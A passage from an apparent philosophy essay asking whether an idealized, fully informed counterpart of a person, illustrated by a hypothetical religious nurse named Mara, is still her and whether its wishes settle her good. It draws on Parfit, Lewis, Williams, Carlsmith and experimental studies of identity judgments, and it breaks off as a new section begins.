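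Connectedness would be very hard to maintain over such a life. To keep half of her 1,000 original states for 1,000 years at a steady rate of loss, Mara could lose only about 0.07% of what remained each year, or roughly seven states in the first decade. If she is 40 when she starts, then after 1,000 years her life so far will make up about as small a share of the counterpart's life as the first 18 months do of a 40-year-old's.

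Parfit imagines people whose bodies last for ever but whose distinctive links last about 500 years. When one of them says "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas", his listeners can't assume that he remembers it, or that his character then was anything like his character now. Parfit suggests that these people should use "I" only for the parts of their lives to which they are most strongly connected, and call the rest earlier or later *selves*. He means this as a way of talking, like dividing English history into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England, and warns against taking it too literally. It works best where there is a sharp break. Where links fade smoothly, as they might over Mara's 1,000 years, he recommends talking directly about degrees of connectedness.

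A gradual change can still seem like a loss of everything. Savage discusses Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, which supplies whatever experiences a person finds desirable. Suppose someone enters it and her mental states change so gradually that no two neighbouring states differ much. Her psychological continuity is complete, yet Savage thinks many of us would recoil from this as in many ways like death. According to Savage, the standard theory misses this because it considers only relations among mental states and ignores the person's relation to the world around her. Mara's counterpart knows the world far better than Mara does, but because it fits 1,000 years into one night, it has spent nearly all of its life away from patients, friends and church.

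### Methuselah

David Lewis discusses a life of about this length, that of Methuselah, who dies at 969 in the Bible. He changes so much over the centuries that hardly anything links the old man to the boy. Lewis thinks it should be *literally* true that Methuselah becomes a different person after about 150 years.

Lewis reaches this view because he wants to keep two claims together. NYU's *Lewis* (2001), a handout on his paper "Survival and Identity", states them: what matters in survival is mental continuity and connectedness, and what matters in survival is identity. If connectedness matters and eventually runs out, identity has to run out with it. So Lewis treats a person as made of *stages*, each of which is the person during some period, and he requires every stage to be suitably linked to every other, not just to the next one.

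Suppose that psychological links last 150 years. Methuselah's stages at 10 and 900 then belong to different people. His stage at 300 belongs with his stage at 200 and with his stage at 400, but those two are 200 years apart and can't belong to one person, so at 300 his body houses at least two people. *Is connectedess necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains that Lewis accepts this result and tries to soften it by changing how we count people. The article contrasts his view with the standard psychological view, on which a future person can be you, and can have what matters in your survival, even if no direct link remains.

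In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit replied to Lewis that fading psychological links show only that Methuselah has changed in quality, not that he is numerically someone else. Becoming someone else would require a break in psychological continuity, and Methuselah's life contains no such break.

His more general objection is that identity and what matters can't coincide, since identity is all or nothing and connectedness has degrees. This affects ordinary lives as well as Methuselah's. You are less connected to yourself in old age than to yourself next year, though you are the same person in both. Parfit argues that if connectedness is part of what matters, someone who cares less about her old age *because* less of her present hopes and loves will survive into it isn't being irrational. (He adds that it may be morally questionable, since her later selves have no vote.)

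The degrees seem to me to count heavily against Lewis's solution.

Wherever Lewis puts the cut-off, a stage just inside it and a stage just outside it are almost equally connected to the young Methuselah, yet only the first is the same person as him. Lewis admits that the choice of cut-off is more or less arbitrary. His view implies that several people share one body, and identity still doesn't fade at the same rate as the psychological connections.

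### Elina Makropulos and the aims one has now

Bernard Williams considers long lives without counting psychological links. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Would Immortality Be Desirable* (2012) retells the story he uses, which comes from a play and an opera. Elina Makropulos is 42 when her father gives her an elixir that lets her live another 300 years without ageing. When the time is up, she could take it again, but she has become bored with life and chooses to die.

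In his essay on the case, Williams says that a person has reason to want an endless life only if it meets two conditions. She must clearly be the one who lives it, and, as she looks forward to it, it must be suitably related to the aims she now has in wanting to survive at all. Over a long enough time, these conditions become hard to meet together. If Elina's character stays the same, she eventually runs out of things that interest her. If it keeps changing so that new things interest her, the later life may no longer satisfy anything she wants now.

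Hauskeller (2021) reports in *When Death Comes Too Late* that most critics have rejected Williams's arguments. Gorman describes a common complaint that Williams asks more of an immortal life than of a mortal one, since nobody demands that a woman of 20 already have the aims that will occupy her at 70. Gorman defends the weaker thesis that some people with special psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but no one has good reason to bet on being one of them.

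The condition about aims is useful even if Williams is wrong about boredom, because it gives Mara a reason to care about *which* links survive. If she wants to go on living so that she can pray and work among fellow believers, the counterpart's life doesn't serve that aim, however many of her memories it keeps. But she may also want to know whether her beliefs about God are true. A thousand years spent finding out would serve that aim, even if she would hate the result. So a believer and an unbeliever can be related in the way Williams requires, provided the believer already cared whether her beliefs were true.

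### Weir's dilemma

People who hope to be radically enhanced usually expect to survive the change. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) argues that their reasons for expecting this conflict with one another. He criticizes transhumanists who hope to become "posthumans", with indefinitely long lives and far greater intelligence, by replacing their nervous systems with artificial parts or transferring their minds to computers. He grants for the sake of argument that the technology would work and that the result would be a conscious person.

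Weir distinguishes an *intuitive* view, on which identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact that probably requires something like an indivisible soul, from a *revisionary* view like Parfit's. People usually want to become posthuman because they expect to escape death and have a wonderful life. If Parfit is right about what matters, this reason makes sense only on the intuitive view. But people usually think they *can* become posthuman because they take themselves to be patterns of memories, values and dispositions that the technology would preserve, which makes sense only on the revisionary view.

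A transhumanist could keep the revisionary view and insist that identity still matters. Ernest Sosa gives the example of someone who values cubes and then learns that cubes are just six-sided solids with square faces. She should keep valuing cubes and start valuing such solids. Weir responds with the example of someone who values amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, she can reasonably value it less. Weir thinks discovering there is no soul is more like learning about the amethyst, because it changes one's idea of the thing's nature.

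Another option is to keep the intuitive view and argue that you would survive anyway. David Chalmers imagines replacing a brain with silicon circuits, 1% at a time, until no neurons are left. He argues that you would surely survive the first replacement, and that each later one is just like it. Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, do the work of the neurons they replace, but Weir thinks relying on this difference assumes that preserving function preserves the person. Parfit can trust a long series of small steps because he defines continuity as a chain of them, but someone who believes in a deeper fact has no guarantee that the person survives the whole series.

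The remaining option is to stop promising survival and value the links for their own sake. Weir expects this to appeal to fewer people, and says he finds the idea of leaving digital replicas of himself unsettling. He also argues that anyone who values the links should want to keep as many as possible, and so should prefer small changes to large ones. Believers in the intuitive view should too, because they can't otherwise be confident of surviving. In his view, every option leaves transhumanism much less radical.

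The argument for small changes is weaker when it relies on psychological links. Parfit values a future person's features as well as her links to the present person, so he can accept losing many links in return for a large improvement. A mind can also gain an enormous amount of knowledge while losing few links, as in the example of the mind with 1,000,000 states. Weir's argument is strongest against replacing the brain, which is his target, and he leaves open how far it extends to milder enhancements.

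Full information accounts don't imply that Mara will enjoy her counterpart's life, so the dilemma doesn't apply to them directly. But it is a problem for a theorist who argues that the counterpart's wishes have a claim on Mara because the counterpart *is* Mara, and that it is Mara because its mind continues hers. If Parfit is right, identity based on psychological continuity can't have the importance this argument requires.

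### Which counterparts are Mara?

The answer depends on whether the grown counterpart still has most of Mara's original states or has lost nearly all of them by small steps. Assuming the right kind of cause and no rival successor, the main views divide as follows:

| View | Most original states survive | Almost none survive |
|---|---|---|
| Standard psychological view | It is Mara, and what matters is preserved | It is still Mara, and what matters is preserved |
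| Parfit | It is Mara, and what matters largely holds | It is still Mara, but much of what matters has gone |
| Lewis | It is the same person as Mara | It is a different person, and what matters has gone |
| Intuitive view | It may be Mara, but the links don't settle it | It may still be Mara, for the same reason |

The bodiless counterpart fails the narrow version of Parfit's criterion, since the normal cause of memory includes a living brain, but it can pass the wider versions. The specified counterpart has memories that match Mara's, but it fails even the widest version unless her experiences caused them, because every version requires some causal connection. A theorist who wants the specified counterpart to continue Mara's mind therefore has to add a causal history to its list of qualities.

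None of the psychological views implies that losing her faith would by itself make Mara a different person. If she kept 990 of her 1,000 states and lost only the ten that make up her religion, the resulting woman would be strongly connected to her by Parfit's measure and well within Lewis's limit. Mara might still say that those ten were the ones she cared about. Parfit can agree that she would have reason to regret losing them, and Williams would want to know whether her remaining life still served her aims, but neither reply implies that the unbeliever is someone else.

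## Do people see an improved person as the same person?

If Mara's faith makes up only ten of her 1,000 mental states, losing it barely affects her psychological continuity. Her friends at church might still say she was no longer the same person. Experiments on how ordinary people judge identity help explain why. They also suggest that people are more likely to see someone as the same person after an improvement than after other changes, which matters here because theorists always present idealization as an improvement.

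### Two versions of Phineas Gage

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the frontal lobe of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker. He survived but became so much crueller that some friends and relatives called him "no longer Gage". Philosophers often cite the story as evidence that a big enough change in someone's mind seems to end that person's existence. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, suspected that people were reacting to the fact that Gage had changed for the worse, rather than to how much he had changed.

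Tobia recruited 140 people online and gave each one of two stories. In one, Phineas enjoys helping people before the accident, and the man who survives it enjoys harming them. In the other, a cruel man becomes a kind one. Participants then read that Art thinks Phineas has changed but is still the same person, while Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists and the survivor is somebody else. They rated their agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly with Art) to 7 (strongly with Bart).

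The average was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when he improved, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so both groups leaned towards saying that he was the same man, and the group that read about an improvement leaned further.

Tobia's second experiment used a story from Parfit. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals arranges to give his future estates to the peasants, and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke the gift, even if he later asks her to. He wants her to regard any later self without those ideals as someone else. In Tobia's altered version, the young man opposes giving the land away and comes to favour it in old age. With another 140 participants, the averages were 3.63 for the original story and 2.85 for the altered one. This result is harder to interpret because Art and Bart now also disagreed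 about whether the old man could release his wife from her promise, so a participant could side with Bart because she thought the promise should stand.

Tobia finds the same pattern in the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery temporarily makes Charlie Gordon, a mentally disabled man, exceptionally intelligent. One commentator thinks the surgery reveals Charlie's real identity, and another describes his later decline as a moment of death, although he ends up very similar to how he was at the beginning. This is the closest of Tobia's cases to an idealization, but the evidence comes from readings of a novel, and Tobia notes that the surgery also makes Charlie crueller and more selfish.

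### Which changes count most

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, compared moral change with other kinds of change. In their first study, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant whose doctors replace part of his brain after a car crash. In one version, Jim thinks and acts as before. In each of the others, he has lost one thing. Participants rated whether the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he could no longer recognize objects, and 3.7 both when he had lost his memories and when he had lost all his desires. It passed the midpoint of the scale, reaching 4.8, only when he had lost his moral conscience.

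Losing one's conscience is a change for the worse, so this study can't show how people see improvements, but the second one can. In it, 209 people rated how much a person would change after taking a pill that permanently removed a single trait and left everything else alone. The scale ran from 0% ("the same person as before") to 100% ("completely different now"). Moral traits averaged 60.7% and personality traits 51.8%, while memories, desires and perception each averaged around 40%.

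Several of the moral traits were vices. Removing psychopathy scored 73.6%, more than removing empathy (64.3%), and removing the trait of being a jerk scored 64.0%. So people regard a moral improvement as a very large change. This is compatible with Tobia's result, despite the apparent conflict, because Tobia asked whether the original man still existed. Someone can think that a cure for psychopathy would change a man greatly and that he would still be the same man.

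The scores for memory varied widely. Losing memories of commuting scored only 21.7%, while losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53.4%. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to people's judgments mainly because of their connection to relationships and moral life.

Moral traits also came first in their other three studies. They asked 318 people which traits would follow a soul into a new body, and 118 people which would survive reincarnation. In the last study, 79 people imagined meeting an old friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes would alter his "true self". The average rating was 62.3% for moral changes, 38.1% for basic cognition and 36.1% for memory. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists Feldman and Wong's 2025 replication of this work as successful. The replication added comparisons with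 ideology and religion.

The list of changes in the old friend included some small steps towards idealization. Knowing the meaning of more words scored 34.3%, and planning ahead better scored 39.2%. Becoming spiritual scored 64.0%. If these ratings are a guide, Mara's friends would be troubled by her counterpart's loss of faith, but not much by how much it knows.

### Reluctance to change oneself

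In the studies so far, people judged somebody else, but Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, asked young, healthy people about taking drugs to enhance their own traits. Across four studies, participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to themselves, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), participants ranked reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental, mathematical ability not far above them, and empathy and kindness as the most fundamental. Participants most often mentioned worries about authenticity.

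Idealization first improves memory and reasoning, which are at the bottom of this ranking. But fully informing someone may also mean changing the kind of trait that people are least willing to alter, as in Norlin's example of the person without empathy.

Riis and colleagues also found that the reluctance depended on how they described the drug. When an advertising tagline presented it as *enabling* the person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, participants were more interested and no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental traits. The wording of a full information account can differ in a similar way. "What Mara would want if she could see clearly" sounds like enabling, while "what a mind with 1,000 more years of experience would want for Mara" doesn't, though both could describe the same counterpart.

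### The true self

An improvement may seem to leave a person intact because people distinguish someone's *true self*, who she really is deep down, from the rest of her character, and assume that the true self is good. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman review the evidence in *The True Self*, using the example of Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol* who becomes generous. Both the miser and the generous man are Scrooge, but readers tend to think that he discovers his true nature when he becomes generous. In experiments, people likewise attribute the change to a man's true self when he becomes a loving father, and to his "surface self" when he becomes a deadbeat one.

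People usually judge themselves more kindly than they judge others, but not when they are asked about the true self. Even misanthropes think that other people are good deep down. The pattern also appears outside the West. Strohminger and colleagues cite research in which people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia regarded the true self as good. They also cite a study in which Hindu Indians and Buddhist Tibetans considered moral features the most central to a person, even though the Tibetans explicitly deny that there is a self.

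People with different values count different things as good, so they also judge the true self differently. Strohminger and colleagues report that liberals tend to attribute a man's homosexual urges to his true self and conservatives don't. The researchers predict similar differences between cultures that disagree about morality.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies of the 2014 paper by Newman, Bloom and Knobe that produced several of these findings. They preregistered the replication and used 803 American participants, compared with 130 and 201 in the originals. Participants again saw morally good changes as reflecting the true self more than bad ones, but the effect was smaller. When participants had to choose between the true self and the surface self, the effect size, which is roughly the share of variation in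 answers that a factor explains, fell from 0.39 to 0.20. The effect of politics rose from a weak 0.04 to 0.35. Liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in changes that fitted their own views. The replication supports the role of the judge's values, but it adds nothing to the cross-cultural evidence because the sample was American.

### Are these judgments about identity at all?

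According to *The Moral Self and Moral Duties*, Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in *Nothing personal* (2018) that researchers in this field conflate personal identity with mere similarity. A participant who says that the cruel Phineas is a different person may mean only that his character has changed, as in Parfit's example of the woman who is "no longer the same person" since her accident. Knobe illustrates the problem in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* with a bank account. If the cruel Phineas tried to withdraw his savings, nobody would refuse him on the grounds that he wasn't Phineas.

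Tobia had tried to prevent this misunderstanding by having Bart say that one person had died and another now existed. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, tested whether this worked. They gave 301 people Tobia's story, adding only that Phineas grew up in Brooklyn. Participants took sides between Art and Bart, then answered questions that use the idea of numerical identity without naming it. One asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. Another asked whether the man after the accident was born in Brooklyn.

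The researchers excluded 33 participants who had counted three or more people. On the Art and Bart question, Tobia's effect appeared again, with averages of 3.32 for the man who got worse and 2.65 for the man who improved. But 92.0% of the first group and 93.1% of the second counted just one person, and both groups mostly agreed that the man was born in Brooklyn.

Schwenkler and colleagues then did the same with Jim, the accountant, keeping 171 of 183 participants. They also removed wording that might imply the patient was Jim. For instance, they said the patient "has no memories" instead of saying he had lost them.

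| Jim after the operation | Average for "still Jim", Strohminger and Nichols | Average for "still Jim", Schwenkler and colleagues | Counted one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.34 | 1.93 | 86.0% |
| No memories | 3.68 | 2.73 | 90.9% |
| No conscience | 4.77 | 3.22 | 93.2% |

Higher averages mean people disagreed more with the claim that he is still Jim. The difference between losing memories and losing conscience was in the same direction as before but not statistically significant. The count of people was no lower when the patient had no conscience than when his mind was unchanged.

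This is good evidence that most participants in the earlier studies didn't think anyone had ceased to exist, but weaker evidence about what they think a person *is*. Being born in Brooklyn is something that happened to a human animal, so participants who were judging whether it was the same animal would have given the same answers. The results therefore fit the organism view very well, but a follower of Locke could object that the questions were biased towards it.

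Even if Starmans and Bloom are right that the earlier studies didn't measure numerical identity, it doesn't follow that those studies measured similarity. The difference between a kind man and a cruel man is the same whichever comes first, so if participants had been judging similarity, Tobia's two stories should have produced the same average.

Urminsky and Bartels, in *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*, therefore propose a third notion, *personal continuity*, which is how far a person's defining characteristics persist. They note that someone whose grandmother has lost much of her mind may say both "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today" without sensing a contradiction. They also describe experiments in which Molouki and Bartels varied whether a change was good or bad and whether people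 expected or wanted it. Improvements disturbed the sense of continuity less than declines did, but what mattered was whether the change fitted what people expected and wanted. Mara neither expects nor wants to lose her faith, so on these findings she would probably see the loss as a break, even if her counterpart calls it progress.

People may also judge changes to themselves differently from changes to others. Urminsky and Bartels report that when people considered changes to themselves, no single kind of change, moral or otherwise, was always the most disruptive. People were more disturbed by changes to features they saw as the cause of many of their other features. Mara's faith sounds much like such a feature, and the finding resembles Noggle's idea that certain concerns make someone who she is psychologically.

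Judgments of continuity can affect how people treat their future selves, even if those judgments have nothing to do with numerical identity. Bartels and Urminsky told some graduating college seniors that life after graduation would greatly change who they were, and told others that their identity would stay stable. The seniors then chose between lottery prizes of a $120 gift certificate in a week or one worth up to $240 in a year. Those told to expect great change chose the earlier prize more often. They behaved as if they agreed with Parfit that weaker connections to a future self can justify caring less about it. Some other studies have found the same link, but at least one did not.

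### Two senses of "same person"

Knobe thinks that people who say the cruel man isn't really Phineas are using the name in a second sense. He compares it to the word "scientist". Suppose a physics professor runs experiments and publishes papers but clings to her theory whatever the evidence. People agree that she is a scientist in one sense, but also that she isn't one if you think about what it really means to be a scientist. Knobe calls "scientist" a *dual character concept*. The first sense depends on fairly superficial features, such as her job, and the second on whether she embodies the values that science is "really all about". He proposes that the man after the accident is clearly Phineas in the first sense, but may not embody what Phineas was really all about.

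Knobe gave each of 205 people one of Tobia's two stories and asked how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the man is clearly still Phineas in one sense but ultimately "not truly Phineas at all". The average was 5.5 when Phineas had become cruel and 4.6 when he had become kind. Knobe thinks the averages differ because nearly everyone believes a kind man is good deep down, whereas people disagree about a cruel man. Some think his cruelty reflects who he really is, and others think there is goodness underneath. The average was above the midpoint even for the improved man, which is a little awkward for the proposal, though the elaborate wording may encourage people to agree with it.

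Two other findings support Knobe. First, the effect isn't confined to people. Participants who read about a revised physics paper were more inclined to say that it was no longer really the same paper if all the good parts had been cut than if all the bad parts had been. Second, participants considered a woman called Robin, who signs an instruction that doctors should not resuscitate her in a certain condition and then changes radically through dementia. They were no less willing to apply her instruction when she had lost her good traits than when she had lost her bad ones. So when people say that someone is "not really her" after a moral decline, they don't seem to conclude that her earlier wishes no longer count.

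### Judging an idealized self

In Knobe's second sense, an idealized counterpart could be *more* truly Mara than Mara is. Nothing can resemble Mara more than she resembles herself, but something else could better embody what she is really all about. Being truly Mara in this sense doesn't require being Mara in the ordinary sense. Knobe points out that one could ask whether Barack Obama embodies Phineas's values, and a stranger could embody Mara's.

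It's also unclear who decides who Mara really is. Her friends at church would probably say that she is a woman of faith and the counterpart has lost touch with who she is. A colleague who thinks religion is a mistake might say that Mara has always been honest and curious, and that the counterpart has finally let these qualities win. Based on the true-self studies, we would expect each of these answers from someone with those values.

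This is a problem for a theorist who defends the counterpart's authority by saying that it is still recognizably Mara. If he recognizes her because he approves of how she has changed, he has already decided which beliefs and traits would be good for her, when his theory was supposed to derive what is good for her from her own informed wishes. His judgment might still be correct, but it can't be an independent check on the idealization.

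The theorist might reply that improvement does help to preserve identity, a possibility Tobia leaves open. If the direction of a change is irrelevant to identity, then intuitions about cases like Gage's are unreliable, because direction influences them. If direction is relevant, then identity depends partly on what is good. Neither possibility helps the theorist, because he either can't rely on these intuitions or has to know whether Mara's loss of faith is an improvement before he can use that to show that the counterpart is Mara.

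He could ask instead how many people there are, since approval doesn't seem to affect the answer. But more than 90% of participants counted one person when Jim had no memories, and also when he had no conscience. This test would therefore almost never rule out a counterpart that grew from Mara, even one that had gone badly wrong.

None of these studies involves a change as large as becoming fully informed. Phineas changes in one respect, each pill removes one trait, and participants rated the old friend's changes one at a time. We can't simply add those ratings to estimate the effect of a larger change. The ratings for three fairly ordinary improvements (knowing more words, planning ahead better and multitasking better) add up to 105.7%, when 100% already means completely different.

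## Must the counterpart be you for its wishes to count?

When Mara's friends at church say that her idealized counterpart isn't really Mara, they probably mean that she can ignore it. Spelled out, their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The counterpart's wishes can settle what is good for Mara only if the counterpart is Mara.
2. A sufficiently idealized counterpart is not Mara.
3. So its wishes can't settle what is good for her.

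The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to keep a full information account has to reject a premise. The word "settle" matters because Mara's friends can agree that other people sometimes *tell* her what is good for her, as the pharmacist does, and deny only that anyone else's wishes could decide it.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "is Mara" means. If it means numerical identity, the premise can be false of the grown counterpart on both the organism view and the standard psychological view, but not on Lewis's view once too few links remain. If it means only "is like Mara", the premise is easy to accept, but the first premise then has to be about likeness too. Requiring exact likeness is too strict, since the man who has just learned that his gin is petrol is no longer exactly as he was. Requiring likeness in central concerns is more reasonable, and amounts to the limit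 on idealization that Noggle proposes. The friends' objection is about identity in the strict sense only if both premises are about numerical identity, and then the first premise needs a defence.

The view that the counterpart must be you has some initial appeal. Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning that who someone is affects what she can take credit or blame for. The idea that identity is the basis of each person's special concern for herself goes back to Plato and Lucretius, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*. Desire-based theories add another reason. If desires decide what is good for Mara, they need to be her own, or the pharmacist's love of sailing would make sailing good for Mara. But as Noggle points out, people repudiate some of their own desires, so even in ordinary life a desire doesn't count just because it is one's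 own.

### Rosati's objection and her concession

Rosati reaches a similar objection through *internalism* about a person's good, roughly the view that something can be good for someone in itself only if she is capable of caring about it. Norlin explains that Rosati has in mind "ordinary optimal conditions", in which the person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information, so the test isn't whether Mara cares at the end of a double shift.

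Suppose the counterpart would want Mara to turn down the clinic job. For an internalist, this wish can bear on Mara's good only if she would care about it when calm and ordinarily well informed. In one version of the requirement, which Shemmer quotes, learning of the wish must have some "pull" for her, though turning down the job needn't appeal to her. Rosati argues that it may have none, because Mara may contend that the fully informed person is "not really her".

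The objection works even if Mara is wrong about this. The account fails the internalist's test if she feels too remote from the counterpart to care what it wants, and passes if she does care, whether or not the counterpart is numerically Mara. So Rosati's objection is about whether Mara cares, and a theory of personal identity can't answer it.

Rosati herself thinks the informed self needn't be the same person as you in the "ordinary sense". On her view, we can give authority to whoever occupies the informed standpoint, provided that standpoint addresses the concerns that made us look for one.

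She describes those concerns at the start of her paper. People often think they could choose well among the lives open to them if they knew, all at once, what each would be like to live. So they imagine an ideal "birds-eye point of view" that takes in every point of view they would have in those lives. Mara has this concern if she lies awake wondering what her life would be like without her faith. She can't easily find out by giving it up for a month. A counterpart that has lived both ways could tell her, and if that is what she wanted to know, it would be odd for her to first demand proof that the counterpart is her.

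The concession also has a limit that Rosati doesn't spell out. If Mara has never wondered about life without faith, and only wants to know whether the clinic pays on time, then none of her concerns requires 1,000 years of reflection. The counterpart would then have authority over her only on the questions she actually has.

Rosati still doesn't think the informed self has authority, because becoming fully informed would change someone's personality so much that we couldn't be sure it hadn't given them repugnant traits. For example, suppose Mara's counterpart has to take in many thousands of deaths to understand every nursing career open to Mara, and becomes callous. It might know exactly how much the clinic's patients would suffer without her and no longer care. This worry doesn't depend on identity either, because people can become callous without becoming someone else.

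Murphy (1999) compares Rosati's objection to a familiar one against John Rawls, who derives principles of justice from what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Critics such as Ronald Dworkin have asked why the decisions of imaginary contractors should bind real people. The same question arises when the imaginary person is oneself. Suppose Mara would have promised to drive her aunt to the airport if her aunt had asked. Her aunt didn't ask, so Mara has no promise to keep, even though she herself would have made it. A full information theorist can reply that his claim is about what is good for Mara, which, unlike a promise, doesn't require her to have done anything. But he still has to explain why a hypothetical wish matters, and it isn't enough to say that the wish would have been Mara's own.

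### Two replies to Rosati

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) defends full information accounts against Rosati. One of Rosati's objections is that such an account identifies a person with her current motives, and so can't properly deal with the question of what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Mara wants to be honest with herself about what she believes, that ideal is part of what the idealization starts from.

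Beaulieu's other reply is that the changes a full information account calls for are beneficial. Some of Loeb's examples seem to support this. He would stop wanting the liquid in a glass if he learned it was poison, and he would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. In both cases the later desire seems better, and the information seems to have improved it.

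Mara's loss of faith is less clearly an improvement of this kind. To call it beneficial we need a standard, and we can't use the counterpart's wishes, because we are trying to find out whether those wishes count. Beaulieu's point about ideals suggests that a change is beneficial if it brings Mara closer to her own ideals. That standard would rule out callousness and, if she wants to reason well, count better reasoning as a benefit. But losing her faith might bring her closer to her ideal of honesty and take her further from her ideal of faithfulness, and the standard gives us no way to choose between the two ideals.

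Sarch (2010) rejects the internalism behind Rosati's objection. He examines five arguments she gives for it and concludes that none succeeds. If he is right, something could be good for Mara even if she were incapable of caring about it, and her indifference to the counterpart would prove little. This defence is awkward for many full information theorists, though, because they based a person's good on her desires so that it would not be alien to her. Without that aim, it is less obvious why we should consult an idealized Mara instead of listing the things that make anyone's life go well.

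### "So what?"

Johnston (1989) expresses a similar doubt more bluntly in a passage from *Dispositional theories of value* that Noggle quotes. Someone who learns that an "ideal" observer values things differently from her may say "So what?" Johnston thinks she can say this "without showing any contempt for reason or value", and that she can coherently believe she has no reason to get into the ideal condition or to correct her values to match those she would have there.

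Johnston applies this to the evaluations that "I or another" would make in ideal conditions, so telling Mara that the observer is *her* wouldn't help.

In his paper for the same symposium, Michael Smith considers a different use of "so what?" People judge how desirable their options are in order to decide what to do. Smith argues that if someone could coherently think "Yes, this is desirable, but so what?", she could also shrug off any further consideration meant to get her to act. He concludes that judging something desirable normally brings some desire for it, although tiredness, despair or apathy can prevent this.

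Johnston's and Smith's points together cast doubt on the claim that "desirable for Mara" simply means "what her counterpart would want for her". If both are right, Mara can coherently be indifferent to what her counterpart would want for her, but not to what she herself judges desirable. So judging that something is desirable seems to be different from judging that her counterpart would want it for her. The theorist could reply that a correct definition needn't be obvious, just as a thirsty person who knows no chemistry may want water and be indifferent to H2O. But we can show that person what she has missed by teaching her some chemistry, and it isn't clear what we would teach Mara.

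Smith also discusses Philippa Foot's example of a rule of etiquette, that one should reply in the third person to a letter written in the third person. Someone can know the rule without caring about it at all. In Smith's terms, she recognizes the norm but doesn't embrace it. Mara could likewise know that her counterpart wants her to turn down the job without caring about what it wants.

She might also doubt that the counterpart is fully informed. Noggle observes that holding something as a value means thinking it really is valuable, so people tend to assume that an ideal observer would share their values. Shemmer imagines receiving a message that claims to come from one's fully informed self, and points out that trusting it requires believing, among other things, that the sender really is fully informed. If Mara gets a message saying that her counterpart has lost its faith, she may readily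 accept that the sender is her. But as a believer, she would take its unbelief as evidence that it had missed something.

### Galaxy Joe

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith examines *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that something is valuable relative to a person because she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization. He thinks a person with full information would be more like a god, with a memory and powers of thought far beyond any human's. He imagines, for example, "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Theorists often write instead as if an ordinary human being could become fully informed with a few modest changes.

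Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world, which consists of very complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny, mirror-like machines. They are computing something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz, but when Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is "no". Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, which he can see the point of, but Galaxy Joe tells him gravely that this would be a terrible mistake.

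Carlsmith considers the objection that nobody like galaxy Joe could be him, but he isn't sure why that would matter. An idealizing subjectivist could say that galaxy Joe's attitudes determine what is valuable for Carlsmith even if they are different people. Perhaps the important relation is some form of psychological continuity. This reply would be a simple way to reject the first premise of the friends' argument, and it fits Parfit's view that identity isn't what matters in survival.

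However, continuity doesn't settle whether Carlsmith should trust galaxy Joe. Even if galaxy Joe grew out of Carlsmith's own mind, he may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't see, or he may have become, in effect, an alien. Similarly, suppose a cult has a reliable method for replacing a woman's beliefs and loyalties a few at a time. On the wide version of Parfit's criterion, her psychology continues throughout, but few people would conclude that the person she becomes has authority over the person she was when she joined.

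Carlsmith raises a related problem with letting the counterpart approve of how it came about. Someone who brainwashed him into caring only about making paperclips could probably also make him think of the process as "seeing the light". He concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap". Likewise, Mara's counterpart looks back on its 1,000 years with satisfaction, but that doesn't show that they went well.

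Carlsmith concludes that a counterpart has authority over a person only if she chooses to give it some. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self, even if every process the friend would have called ideal leads to it. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," he writes. Carlsmith holds that he himself can consult any number of possible advisers, "Joe or non-Joe", and choose which to listen to.

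Still, he doesn't trust them all equally. One adviser he often imagines is a ghost version of himself that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts it more because of this limit, and calls it more "me". He means that he can understand how the ghost thinks. He can hardly mean numerical identity, since that doesn't come in degrees.

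If Carlsmith is right, a full information account can't do what its defenders want, which is to explain how Mara could be wrong about what is good for her. She could hardly be wrong if the counterpart's wishes counted only when she chose to accept them. Carlsmith allows that people make instrumental mistakes, such as drinking petrol they think is gin, but he thinks that some choices about what to value create a standard instead of being right or wrong by an existing one.

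### The same wish from four people

We can test the first premise more directly by holding the wish fixed and changing who has it. Suppose that each of these people wants Mara to turn down the clinic job:

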